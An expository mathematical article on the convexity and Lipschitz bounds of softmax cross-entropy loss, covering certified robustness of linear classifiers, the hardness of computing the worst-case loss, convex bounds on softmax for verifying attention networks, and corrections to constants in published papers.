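# Convexity and Lipschitz Bounds of the Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss in Robustness Analysis

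## The classifier, its loss and what a robustness certificate promises

Softmax cross-entropy is the usual loss function for training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The classifier computes one score per class, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the scores depend linearly on the input, the loss is both convex and Lipschitz continuous in the input. Convexity means that the graph of the loss never bends downward, and Lipschitz continuity means that the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The classifier's weights are enough to compute such a multiple.

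Both properties matter in robustness analysis, the study of how badly a classifier can err when someone alters its inputs slightly. A bound on the rate of change can show that no weakness remains, which testing cannot do, because the bound covers every alteration up to a given size. However, such a bound may be far too pessimistic to be useful, and much of the research concerns how to tighten it.

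### The linear softmax classifier

Take an input x, which is a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and K possible classes. A linear classifier consists of a weight matrix W with K rows and d columns and a vector b of K offsets. It computes

z = Wx + b.

The entries of z are the class scores, or logits. Row j of W is the class weight vector w_j, so the score of class j is z_j = w_j · x + b_j, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

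p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

The exponentials are all positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to one. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) therefore ignore a final softmax layer in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* when they check whether a prediction can change.

For an input whose true class is y, the cross-entropy loss is ℓ(x, y) = −log p_y. Putting in the softmax formula and splitting the logarithm of the quotient gives

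ℓ(x, y) = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_y.

The first term, log-sum-exp, is a smooth approximation of the largest score that is never below it and never exceeds it by more than log K. The loss is therefore close to zero when the true class is far ahead, and when another class leads, it grows roughly as fast as that class's lead. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write the same loss as log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k − z_y)), which shows that the loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it.

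For example, suppose there are two input features and three classes, with b = 0, input x = (1, 0.5) and class 1 as the true class.

| Class | Class weight vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.844 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.114 |
| 3 | (0, 4) | 2 | 0.042 |

The classifier gets this input right, with a loss of about 0.170.

This small model deserves attention for two reasons. First, it is multiclass logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) analyses it under that name. Second, it is the last stage of most deep classifiers. The earlier layers convert the input into a list of features, and a linear layer with softmax then converts the features into class probabilities. Any result about the linear classifier and its input therefore also applies to this last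 layer and its features. Such a result does not show how far a small change in the pixels can move the features, which is where most of the difficulty with deep networks lies.

### Searching for an attack and proving that there is none

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that makes the classifier misclassify x + δ although it classifies x correctly. The problem arose early in spam filtering, where senders have an incentive to reword a message until it passes the filter. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that deep image classifiers are also vulnerable, often to changes too small for a person to see, and called the altered inputs adversarial examples. They found such examples for linear softmax classifiers too, so depth cannot be the whole explanation.

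A norm measures the size of a change by assigning a size to a vector. Three norms are common. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. The change δ = (0.3, −0.4) has size 0.7 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ∞. All points within distance ε of x form a norm ball, which in the plane is a diamond for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞. The choice of norm determines the kind of attack considered. Hein and Andriushchenko describe ℓ∞ perturbations as changing every feature slightly, ℓ1 perturbations as concentrating on a few features, or in the extreme case on one, and ℓ2 perturbations as more spread out than ℓ1 perturbations but still localised.

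There are two ways to pose the attacker's problem. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, fix the radius ε and look for the point in the ball where the loss is highest. Hein and Andriushchenko instead look for the smallest δ that changes the predicted class. For a deep network both problems are non-convex, so a search can settle on a mediocre answer when a better one exists.

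A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, and a proof gives a lower bound. If a search finds a harmful perturbation of size 0.8, the smallest one has size at most 0.8. If the search finds nothing within distance 0.5, either the ball of that radius contains no adversarial example or the search was too weak to find one. Establishing 0.5 as a lower bound requires a proof that covers all the infinitely many points in the ball. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) calls the size of the smallest harmful perturbation the minimum adversarial distortion and uses the lower bound as the certificate.

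The distinction has mattered in practice. Tsuzuku and colleagues recall that new attacks broke many of the defences in papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, soon after it announced its acceptances. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs that an attack finds during training, has held up better but has a similar limitation. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking* that, because the attack only approximates the worst perturbation, the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. That loss can be high even when the bound is low.

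The certified radius of an input is a distance within which provably no perturbation changes the predicted class. An image with a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 keeps its predicted class under every change of Euclidean length up to 0.5, whether the change is deliberate or accidental, such as sensor noise.

A certificate does not guarantee that the classifier's label is correct. If a classifier confidently takes a cat for a dog, a certificate establishes only that it will make the same mistake on all nearby images. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and 70 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified robust accuracy at 0.5 is 70%. If an attack within that radius makes the classifier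 mislabel 15 of the 90, its true robust accuracy is between 70% and 75%.

Brau and colleagues stress that being robust is different from being certifiable. A network may resist every perturbation of a given size even though nobody has a practical way to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier has a closed formula for the distance from any input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

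### Lipschitz constants, norms and margins

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. The function f(t) = 3t + 1 has Lipschitz constant 3, while f(t) = t² has none on the whole line, because it grows ever steeper. The two sides of the inequality may use different norms, and the value of L depends on both, so a Lipschitz constant means little until one names them. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write K_{p→q} for a constant with the ℓp norm on inputs and the ℓq norm on outputs.

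A Lipschitz constant for the loss is already a kind of certificate. If the loss at some input is 0.2 and its Lipschitz constant is 4, no perturbation of size 0.1 can raise the loss above 0.6. The predicted class needs separate treatment because it jumps from one label to another at a decision boundary, and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. In the literature, a "Lipschitz classifier" is therefore one whose scores have a known Lipschitz constant.

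For a smooth function with a single output on a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant is the largest size of its gradient, measured in the dual of the norm used for the inputs. The dual norm of a vector g is the largest value of g · δ over all δ of size at most 1, which is the most that a perturbation of unit size can increase a linear function with slope g. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. For example, if g = (2, −1) and an attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.1, the best move is to raise the first coordinate by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.1. This increases the function by 0.3, which is 0.1 times the ℓ1 norm of g. No other move does better, by Hölder's inequality, |g · δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hein and Andriushchenko use this inequality to turn a bound on gradients into a bound on perturbations.

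A matrix stretches some vectors more than others, and its operator norm is the largest stretching factor. The matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has operator norm 2 when ℓ2 measures both inputs and outputs. With these norms, the operator norm is called the spectral norm and equals the matrix's largest singular value. With ℓ∞ on both sides, it is the largest ℓ1 norm of any row. The map from x to z = Wx + b has the operator norm of W as its Lipschitz constant, because b cancels in the difference between two outputs. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the individual constants, so applying a map with constant 2 after a map with constant 3 gives a constant of at most 6. The true value can be much smaller, because the first map need not send the direction it stretches most to the direction the second stretches most.

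The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class, so scores of 7 and 4 give a margin of 3. Dividing the smallest margin by a Lipschitz constant that holds for every margin gives a certified radius. If the smallest margin is 3 and no margin can shrink by more than 6 per unit of perturbation, the prediction stays the same for any perturbation smaller than 0.5. A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness, because it can vanish within a very short distance if the function is steep enough.

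Convexity is a property of shape. A function f is convex if, for all u and v and every t between 0 and 1,

f(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ t f(u) + (1 − t) f(v),

so that the straight line between two points of the graph never passes below the graph. The function t² is convex. The sine function is not, because near each crest the line runs underneath the curve. Log-sum-exp is convex, and the loss of a linear softmax classifier inherits this property.

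### From layer norms to a joint statement

The use of Lipschitz constants against adversarial examples goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who bounded the Lipschitz constant of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, by multiplying the operator norms of its layers. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist. In 2017 Hein and Andriushchenko derived guarantees for individual inputs, and Cisse and colleagues showed that the average loss under attack exceeds the ordinary average loss by at most ε times the product of two Lipschitz constants, one for the loss as a function of the scores and one for the network. In 2018 Cranko and colleagues stated without proof that the loss of the linear softmax classifier is convex in x and that the operator norm of W bounds its Lipschitz constant. Their bound lacks the factor of √2 that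 Cisse and colleagues include for the loss when the scores are measured in ℓ2, and this factor is needed in general. In *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020), Cranko, Shi and colleagues proved that a Lipschitz penalty gives the exact worst-case average loss over a set of data distributions when the loss is convex, but only an upper bound for other losses.

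## Why the loss is convex in the input and what convexity gives

Cranko and colleagues stated that the loss of a linear softmax classifier is convex in its input, and two short proofs show this. One uses no calculus and leads to bounds on the worst loss an attacker can cause. The other gives a formula for the loss's curvature in each direction.

### Two proofs of convexity

Take any list of probabilities q_1, …, q_K and write H(q) = −Σ_k q_k log q_k for its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Then

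Σ_k q_k z_k + H(q) ≤ log Σ_k exp(z_k).

This holds because the left side equals Σ_k q_k log(exp(z_k)/q_k), a weighted average of logarithms. The logarithm is concave, so this average is at most the logarithm of the weighted average of exp(z_k)/q_k, which is log Σ_k exp(z_k). The two sides are equal when q equals the softmax probabilities p. Log-sum-exp is therefore the pointwise maximum of a family of functions, one for each q, each affine in z (linear plus a constant).

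The maximum of a set of affine functions is convex, just as the upper edge of a set of crossing lines never bends downward. Log-sum-exp is the maximum of a set of functions that are affine in the scores z. Since z = Wx + b, these functions are also affine in x, so log-sum-exp of the scores is convex in x. The loss is log-sum-exp minus the affine term z_y, and subtracting an affine term preserves convexity.

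The second proof uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A smooth function is convex exactly when vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every direction v. The derivative of log-sum-exp with respect to z_j is p_j, and differentiating again gives diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The same matrix appears in eCampusOntario's *Log-Sum-Exp (LSE) Function and Properties* and in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020), which also shows that its eigenvalues never exceed 0.5. The chain rule then gives the Hessian of the loss in x:

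H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

vᵀHv = Σ_j p_j (w_j · v)² − (Σ_j p_j w_j · v)².

The last expression is a mean of squares minus the square of a mean, which makes it the variance of w_j · v when class j has probability p_j. A variance cannot be negative, so the loss is convex.

The number w_j · v is the rate at which the score of class j rises as the input moves along v. The loss therefore curves most when the scores of plausible classes rise at very different rates. In the three-class example, moving along the second feature changes the scores at rates 4, 0 and 4, and with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 their variance is about 1.62. Along the first feature the rates are 3, 3 and 0, and their variance is only 0.36 because the one class that differs, class 3, is unlikely.

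Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so the variance vanishes only if w_j · v is the same for every class. All scores then change by the same amount along v, and the loss stays constant. Along any straight line, the loss is therefore either constant or strictly convex. The differences between K class weight vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions, which leaves at least d − K + 1 independent flat directions when d ≥ K. A linear classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels and ten classes, has at least 775 of them, while the three-class example has none. The loss can also be steep but nearly straight when the classifier is confidently wrong, because one class holds nearly all the probability and the variance is tiny.

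The discussion so far holds the weights fixed. With x fixed instead, the scores are affine in W and b, so the loss is also convex in the weights, and training a linear softmax classifier cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. However, the loss is not convex in W and x jointly. Suppose there is one feature and two classes, with scores wx and 0, and the first class is correct. The loss log(1 + exp(−wx)) is 0.018 at both w = x = 2 and w = x = −2, but log 2, about 0.693, at their midpoint w = x = 0. Convexity makes it easy to minimise the loss over W in training, but helps much less when an attacker maximises it over x.

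### A guaranteed rise and a check at the corners

A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then

ℓ(x + δ, y) ≥ ℓ(x, y) + g · δ

for every perturbation δ, large or small. The gradient is g = Σ_k p_k w_k − w_y, the average class weight vector under the softmax probabilities minus that of the true class. Maximising g · δ over the ball of radius ε shows that the worst loss there is at least ℓ(x, y) + ε‖g‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm.

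In the example, g is about (−0.126, −0.457), with Euclidean length 0.474. For ε = 0.2 in ℓ2, the worst loss is at least 0.170 + 0.095 = 0.265. The actual maximum is about 0.302, and a single step of length 0.2 along the gradient reaches 0.301. Convexity guarantees that such a step raises the loss, whereas on the non-convex loss of a deep network it can overshoot and even lower the loss.

Convexity also gives an upper bound on the loss when the attacker's region is a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so the loss there is at most the same weighted average of the corner losses. The loss therefore reaches its maximum at a corner. This is a special case of Bauer's maximum principle, which *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* uses in its proofs. A loss below log 2 means the true class has a probability above one half, so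 the classifier predicts it. If the loss is below log 2 at every corner, the classifier is correct throughout the polytope.

The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 around x = (1, 0.5) is a square, and the losses at its corners are 0.331, 0.284, 0.141 and 0.084. All four are below 0.693, so the classifier is correct throughout the square, and the true class keeps a probability of at least 0.718. The test is sufficient but not necessary, because a classifier that gives the true class a probability of 0.4 and two other classes 0.3 each is correct with a loss of 0.916. For a linear classifier, checking that each corner gets the right class would be enough, because the margins are linear, but the corner losses also bound how much confidence the classifier can lose.

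This is most useful when the ball has few corners. An ℓ1 ball in d dimensions has only 2d, each of which changes a single feature by ε, so 1,568 evaluations give the exact worst loss for an MNIST image. An ℓ∞ ball has 2^d corners, about 10^236 for the same image. An ℓ2 ball has no corners, so although the maximum still lies on its surface, it could be at any point there.

### Why the worst loss is hard to compute

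The tangent bound guarantees an attacker a minimum increase in the loss, but it does not limit how large the increase can be. Finding that limit means maximizing a convex function over the allowed perturbations, and such a problem can have many separate local maxima.

A gradient search can miss the worst-case input even with one feature and three classes. Suppose the true class has score 0, class 2 has score x − 1, and class 3 has score −10x − 5. At x = 0 the loss is 0.318 and its slope is positive, because class 2 is the more likely competitor. An attacker who may move x by up to 1 and follows the gradient ends at x = 1, where the loss is 0.693. At x = −1, where class 3 has the highest score, the loss is 5.008.

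An attacker can try both ends of the range when there is one feature, but no general shortcut is known for hundreds. Ben-Tal and Roos (2021), in *Beyond local optimality conditions*, recall that maximising a convex function over a bounded convex set is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class NP. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimisation for machine learning, derives the hardness of quadratic problems over a cube from MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. If each node i has a number x_i between −1 and 1, the sum of (x_i − x_j)²/4 over all edges is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube, where every x_i is 1 or −1 and the sum counts the edges between the two groups.

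How hard it is to maximise a convex function over a box depends on the function. *Computational complexity of norm-maximization* (1990) proves that maximising positive definite quadratic forms over vectors with entries ±1 is NP-hard, but it also gives an efficient algorithm for maximising the Euclidean norm over any rectangular box. Log-sum-exp therefore needs to be considered separately.

The closest results come from robust geometric programming, a branch of optimisation whose constraints limit log-sum-exp functions with uncertain coefficients. Hsiung, Kim and Boyd (2007), in *Tractable approximate robust geometric programming*, left open whether one can handle the worst case efficiently when the uncertain parameters range over a polyhedron or an ellipsoid. Chassein and Goerigk, in *Robust Geometric Programming is co-NP hard*, gave a negative answer for polyhedra. They start from the partition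 problem, which asks whether whole numbers a_1, …, a_N split into two groups with equal sums. They then maximise

Σ_l (2^(u_l) + 2^(−u_l))

over the box −1 ≤ u_l ≤ 1, cut by the plane Σ_l a_l u_l = 0. Each term reaches its maximum of 2.5 only at u_l = ±1, so the total reaches 2.5N only if some choice of signs balances the numbers, and such a choice is an equal split. If there is no equal split, the total falls short of 2.5N by at least 1/(2N(a_max + 1)), where a_max is the largest of the numbers. Taking the logarithm does not move the maximum.

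This proof depends on the cutting plane, because over the full box every term can reach 2.5 on its own. An attacker's ℓ∞ ball is a full box, and no published theorem on log-sum-exp seems to cover exactly that case, but the MAX-CUT argument can be adapted to it in a few lines. The true class has the zero weight vector, and each edge between nodes i and j adds two wrong classes with scores x_i − x_j and x_j − x_i. At a corner of the cube, an edge within a group contributes 2 to the sum of exponentials, and an edge between the groups contributes e² + e⁻², about 7.52. With m edges, c of them between the groups, the loss is about log(1 + 2m + 5.52c). Finding the highest loss therefore solves MAX-CUT, so computing the exact worst loss over an ℓ∞ ball is NP-hard.

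That construction needs two classes per edge. The problem is easier if the number of classes K stays fixed, because the perturbation affects the loss only through K − 1 score differences. Many corners of the box then map to the interior of the set of reachable differences and cannot give the maximum. The number of remaining corners grows roughly as d^(K−2). For a linear MNIST classifier, this can still leave about 7 × 10^18 corners, too many to check one by one.

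Some instances are easy to solve even though the problem is hard in the worst case. *Global Nonconvex Optimization with Integer Variables* (2025) maximises log-sum-exp under linear constraints in five problems with 10 to 50 variables, some of which are restricted to 0 or 1. The solver BARON found the optimum of each in less than a tenth of a second. However, these problems have far fewer variables than an image has pixels.

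### Bounding the worst loss from above

Deciding whether the predicted class can change is far easier than maximizing the loss over the ball. Let a_k = z_k − z_y be the lead of class k over the true class, and let v_k = w_k − w_y be the difference of their weight vectors. The largest lead that class k can reach in the ball is a_k + ε‖v_k‖_*. If this is negative for all K − 1 competitors, no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction. This check can use a different worst perturbation for each competitor, whereas in the loss a single perturbation affects all of them at once.

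Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, work out the consequences for several losses. With two classes there is only one competitor, and the worst logistic loss has a closed formula. So does the worst multiclass hinge loss, which depends only on the competitor that violates a required margin by the most. Softmax cross-entropy has no closed formula of this kind. Using the same entropy representation as the first convexity proof, Shen and colleagues obtain

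max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y) = max over q of { Σ_k q_k a_k + H(q) + ε‖Σ_k q_k v_k‖_* }.

For a fixed q, the best perturbation follows from the dual norm, but the remaining maximisation over q is still non-convex. The norm of an average is at most the average of the norms. Replacing the first by the second gives an upper bound that is easy to compute:

log Σ_k exp(a_k + ε‖v_k‖_*).

In the example with ε = 0.2 in ℓ2, this bound is 0.331, while the true maximum is 0.302. The bound is too high because the worst case for class 2 lowers the second feature by 0.2 and the worst case for class 3 lowers the first by 0.2. Doing both would take a perturbation of length 0.283, which is more than ε allows. The ℓ∞ ball allows both at once, so the bound is exact there.

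The bound exceeds the true worst-case loss by at most log K. If M is the largest value of a_k + ε‖v_k‖_*, counting 0 for the true class, the true worst-case loss is at least M and the bound is at most M + log K. For ten classes, the error is therefore at most about 2.3. That is small next to a loss of 20 but large next to a loss of 0.3, and robustness is usually in question at losses near 0.3.

Shen and colleagues use the bound to train the last layer of deep networks under perturbations of its input features. An earlier method estimated the worst loss with a single gradient step, which can underestimate it, as in adversarial training. The upper bound avoids this and remains convex in the last layer's weights for fixed features.

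Hsiung and colleagues instead replace log-sum-exp with an upper bound that is the maximum of finitely many affine functions. The worst case of this maximum is easy to find because one can maximize each affine function separately. The number of affine functions needed for a given accuracy grows rapidly with the number of exponentials, so they first break a long log-sum-exp into a chain of two-term ones, which makes the bound more conservative.

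### Convex and concave bounds on softmax probabilities

Some verification problems concern the probabilities themselves. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use softmax in their attention layers to set how strongly each part of the input influences the others. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, must therefore bound these intermediate softmax outputs too.

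A softmax probability is neither convex nor concave in the scores. With two classes, p_1 = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), where t = z_1 − z_2. Between t = −4 and t = 0, the curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints (0.119 against 0.259 at the midpoint). Between t = 0 and t = 4, it lies above the corresponding line (0.881 against 0.741 at the midpoint). However, the reciprocal 1/p_1 is convex because it is a sum of exponentials of score differences, and log p_1 is concave because it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss for class 1, which is convex.

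In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) build on these two facts. They assume that each score lies in a known interval and look for a convex function below p_1 and a concave function above it. The region between these functions is convex, so a verifier can search it with standard convex optimisation. Let S = 1 + Σ_{k≥2} exp(z_k − z_1), so that p_1 = 1/S, and let p_low and p_high be the smallest and largest values of p_1 that the intervals for the score differences allow.

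Their first pair of bounds uses the reciprocal. An exponential lies below its chord, the straight line between its values at the two ends of an interval. Replacing each exponential in S with its chord gives an affine function that is at least S, and its reciprocal is a convex lower bound on p_1. For the upper bound they replace the curve 1/S with its own chord, which gives

p_1 ≤ p_high + p_low − p_high · p_low · S.

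The right side is concave, because S is convex and has a negative coefficient.

The second pair of bounds uses the logarithm. For the upper bound, Wei and colleagues write p_1 = exp(−log S) and replace the outer exponential with its chord between log p_low and log p_high. The resulting bound is concave because −log S is concave. For the lower bound, they write p_1 = exp(z_1)/Σ_k exp(z_k) and replace the exponentials in the denominator with chords. A variant first subtracts the score with the largest midpoint from all the others, which reduces the error when one class dominates. With two classes, they instead replace log S with a chord.

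For two classes whose score difference ranges from −2 to 2, the bounds at equal scores, where the true probability is 0.5, are as follows.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (p_low, p_high) | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The linear upper bound here is worse than the constant. Wei and colleagues prove that the reciprocal bounds are never looser than the linear ones, and that the logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the reciprocal one. With more than two classes, neither the reciprocal nor the logarithmic lower bound is always tighter. In simulations, the average gap for the logarithmic upper bound was roughly half that for the reciprocal one.

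Many verifiers accept only linear bounds, so Wei and colleagues also take tangent planes to their curved bounds at the midpoint of the score intervals. They tested these on the first 500 MNIST test images with three attention networks. Compared with the earlier linear bounds, the variant logarithmic ones raised the share of images certified for changes of up to 5/256 per pixel from 67.8% to 81.2% on the smallest network, from 30.0% to 71.6% on the middle one and from 13.0% to 41.2% on the largest. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gains were at most about two percentage points.

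They also bounded the worst average cross-entropy loss of an ensemble of five MNIST networks. For changes of up to 4/256, the bound fell only from 0.726 to 0.690, while the average time per image rose from 11 to 92 seconds with a general-purpose solver. The improvement may have been small because the bounds on the layers before softmax were the same in both cases.

Verifiers often need only the smallest value of a weighted sum Σ_j c_j p_j of softmax outputs when each score lies in its own interval. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) computes this minimum exactly, without convex bounds on softmax. When only one score varies, the sum either rises or falls throughout that score's interval, so the minimum lies at a corner even though the function is not convex. After sorting the coefficients c_j, the method sets the scores with the smallest coefficients to their upper limits and the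 rest to their lower limits, trying each possible dividing point. This requires checking K + 1 candidates instead of 2^K. In simulations with 128 scores, the method took 0.08 seconds, compared with 2.0 for the logarithmic bounds of Wei and colleagues, and reduced the average gap to the best attack from 0.677 to 0.543. On a small attention network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the certified share was 77.8%, compared with 20.3% for CROWN, a standard verifier based on linear bounds. Linear relaxation is still used, for example in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

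Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no method can do better if it knows only the separate score intervals. Reducing the input region to those intervals can make the bound much looser, as the three-class example shows. Over the square of radius 0.2, the scores range over 5 ± 1.4, 3 ± 0.6 and 2 ± 0.8. The lowest probability of class 1 that these intervals allow gives a loss of 0.896, well above log 2, but the largest loss in the square is only 0.331. The intervals allow the score of class 1 to be at its minimum while the other two are at their maximum, but the inputs that minimise the first score also lower the others.

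## How fast the softmax and the loss change with the class scores

When an attacker alters an input, the class scores change, which changes the loss. The weight matrix affects how the scores depend on the input, but not how the loss depends on the scores. For a given norm, the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the scores is therefore the same for every classifier that ends in softmax and cross-entropy.

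Papers often confuse the Lipschitz constant of the loss with that of the softmax map. With scores measured in the ℓ2 norm, the constant is √2 for the loss, which turns K scores into a single number, and 1/2 for softmax, which turns them into K probabilities, also measured in ℓ2. Other published values include 2 for the loss, and 1 and 1/4 for softmax.

The cross-entropy loss −log p_y has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the class scores. This constant cannot be found by multiplying the softmax constant by a constant for the logarithm, because the slope of −log p_y with respect to p_y is −1/p_y, which grows without limit in magnitude as p_y approaches zero. The derivative of p_y with respect to z_j is p_y(1 − p_y) for j = y and −p_y p_j for every other class. Multiplying by −1/p_y cancels the factor p_y and leaves p_y − 1 and p_j, which are both bounded. *A direct proof of a unified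 law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (2024) uses the same cancellation. Its general method multiplies two worst-case constants, but for cross-entropy it bounds the log-probability of a class directly and obtains 2L when the scores have Lipschitz constant L.

### The steepest slope of the loss

After the cancellation, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is

∇_z ℓ = p − e_y,

where e_y is the vector with 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. In the three-class example it is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042). The entries always add up to zero, since adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

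Let r be the exponent of the norm for changes in the scores (the letter p already stands for the probabilities), and let q be the dual exponent, so that 1/r + 1/q = 1. For finite q,

‖p − e_y‖_q^q = (1 − p_y)^q + Σ_{k≠y} p_k^q ≤ 2(1 − p_y)^q.

The inequality holds because the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, and the sum of the q-th powers of nonnegative numbers is at most the q-th power of their sum. Taking the q-th root gives

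‖p − e_y‖_q ≤ 2^(1/q) (1 − p_y) < 2^(1/q).

For q = ∞, the norm is the largest entry, 1 − p_y, which fits the formula if 1/∞ counts as 0.

Softmax never gives the true class a probability of zero, so the slope never reaches 2^(1/q), but it gets arbitrarily close as the probability of one wrong class approaches 1. The table gives the dual norm of the gradient for two classes when the wrong class's score exceeds the true class's by 0, 2 and 5.

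| Norm for scores | Dual norm | Lead 0 | Lead 2 | Lead 5 | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 0.707 | 1.246 | 1.405 | √2 ≈ 1.414 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 1.000 | 1.762 | 1.987 | 2 |

With more than two classes the limits are the same, provided one wrong class takes nearly all the probability.

When a wrong class is far ahead, the loss nearly equals its lead over the true class, so each of the three constants is the most that a change of size 1 in the scores can widen that lead. In ℓ∞, an attacker can raise the wrong score by 1 and lower the true one by 1, which widens the lead by 2. In ℓ2, the best choice is to raise one and lower the other by about 0.707, which widens the lead by about 1.414. In ℓ1, the sizes of the two movements add up to 1, so the lead grows by 1 however the attacker divides the change between the scores.

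These are worst cases over all possible scores. At a particular point, the bound 2^(1/q)(1 − p_y) is often much smaller. In the example it is 0.221 for ℓ2, and the gradient's actual length is 0.198. But a perturbation that lowers p_y also makes the loss steeper, so the slope at the starting point does not bound the loss over a whole ball.

### Why some papers have 2 instead of √2

Wu Fung and Berkels (2024), in *A Generalization Bound for a Family of Implicit Networks*, bound how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. They derive the gradient p − e_y correctly and then apply the triangle inequality to its Euclidean length:

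‖p − e_y‖₂ ≤ ‖p‖₂ + ‖e_y‖₂ ≤ 2.

The first inequality is an equality only if p and e_y point in opposite directions, which is impossible because neither vector has a negative entry. Expanding the square instead gives

‖p − e_y‖₂² = ‖p‖₂² + 1 − 2p_y < 2,

and hence √2, the factor that Cisse and colleagues used in 2017. The value 2 is still a valid upper bound, so the theorem stands. But the loss constant multiplies the term of the bound that grows with the number of parameters, and √2 would shrink that term by 29%.

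The factor 2 also appears in *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how reliably classifiers withstand random noise. The paper assumes that a network's scores change at most L_θ times as fast as its parameters, and concludes that the loss changes at most 2L_θ times as fast. The factor 2 is the best possible if the scores are measured in ℓ∞, but √2 is enough for ℓ2, so a 2 given without a norm may be 41% too large.

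### Nair's proof that the softmax constant is 1/2

Since softmax is the gradient of log-sum-exp, its Jacobian J is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ from the second convexity proof. If we measure both the scores and the probabilities in the ℓ_r norm, the Lipschitz constant of softmax is the supremum of the operator norm ‖J‖_r over all score vectors.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that this supremum is 1/2 for every r ≥ 1. The proof starts with the two norms that one can read off the matrix. The ℓ∞ operator norm is the largest sum of absolute values in a row, and for row i this sum is

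p_i(1 − p_i) + Σ_{j≠i} p_i p_j = 2p_i(1 − p_i).

The product t(1 − t) is at most 1/4, so no absolute row sum exceeds 1/2. The ℓ1 operator norm is the largest absolute column sum, which equals the largest absolute row sum because J is symmetric.

An interpolation inequality then covers the norms in between:

‖J‖_r ≤ ‖J‖_1^(1/r) ‖J‖_∞^(1−1/r).

This inequality is a special case of the Riesz–Thorin theorem, and Nair also proves it directly from Hölder's inequality. Both factors on the right are powers of numbers no greater than 1/2, and the exponents sum to 1, so ‖J‖_r is at most 1/2. In the three-class example, the absolute row sums are 0.264, 0.202 and 0.080. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of J are therefore 0.264, and the ℓ2 norm is 0.217.

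Whether any score vector attains 1/2 depends on the norm. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms equal 1/2 when one class has probability exactly 1/2. The scores (log(K − 1), 0, …, 0) achieve this for any K. With three classes, they give probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, where the ℓ2 norm is only 0.375. For r strictly between 1 and ∞, Nair shows that the norm equals 1/2 only if two classes have probability 1/2 each and all others have zero. With two classes, equal scores meet this condition. With three or more, softmax cannot produce the zeros, but it can get arbitrarily close when two scores are equal and the rest are far lower.

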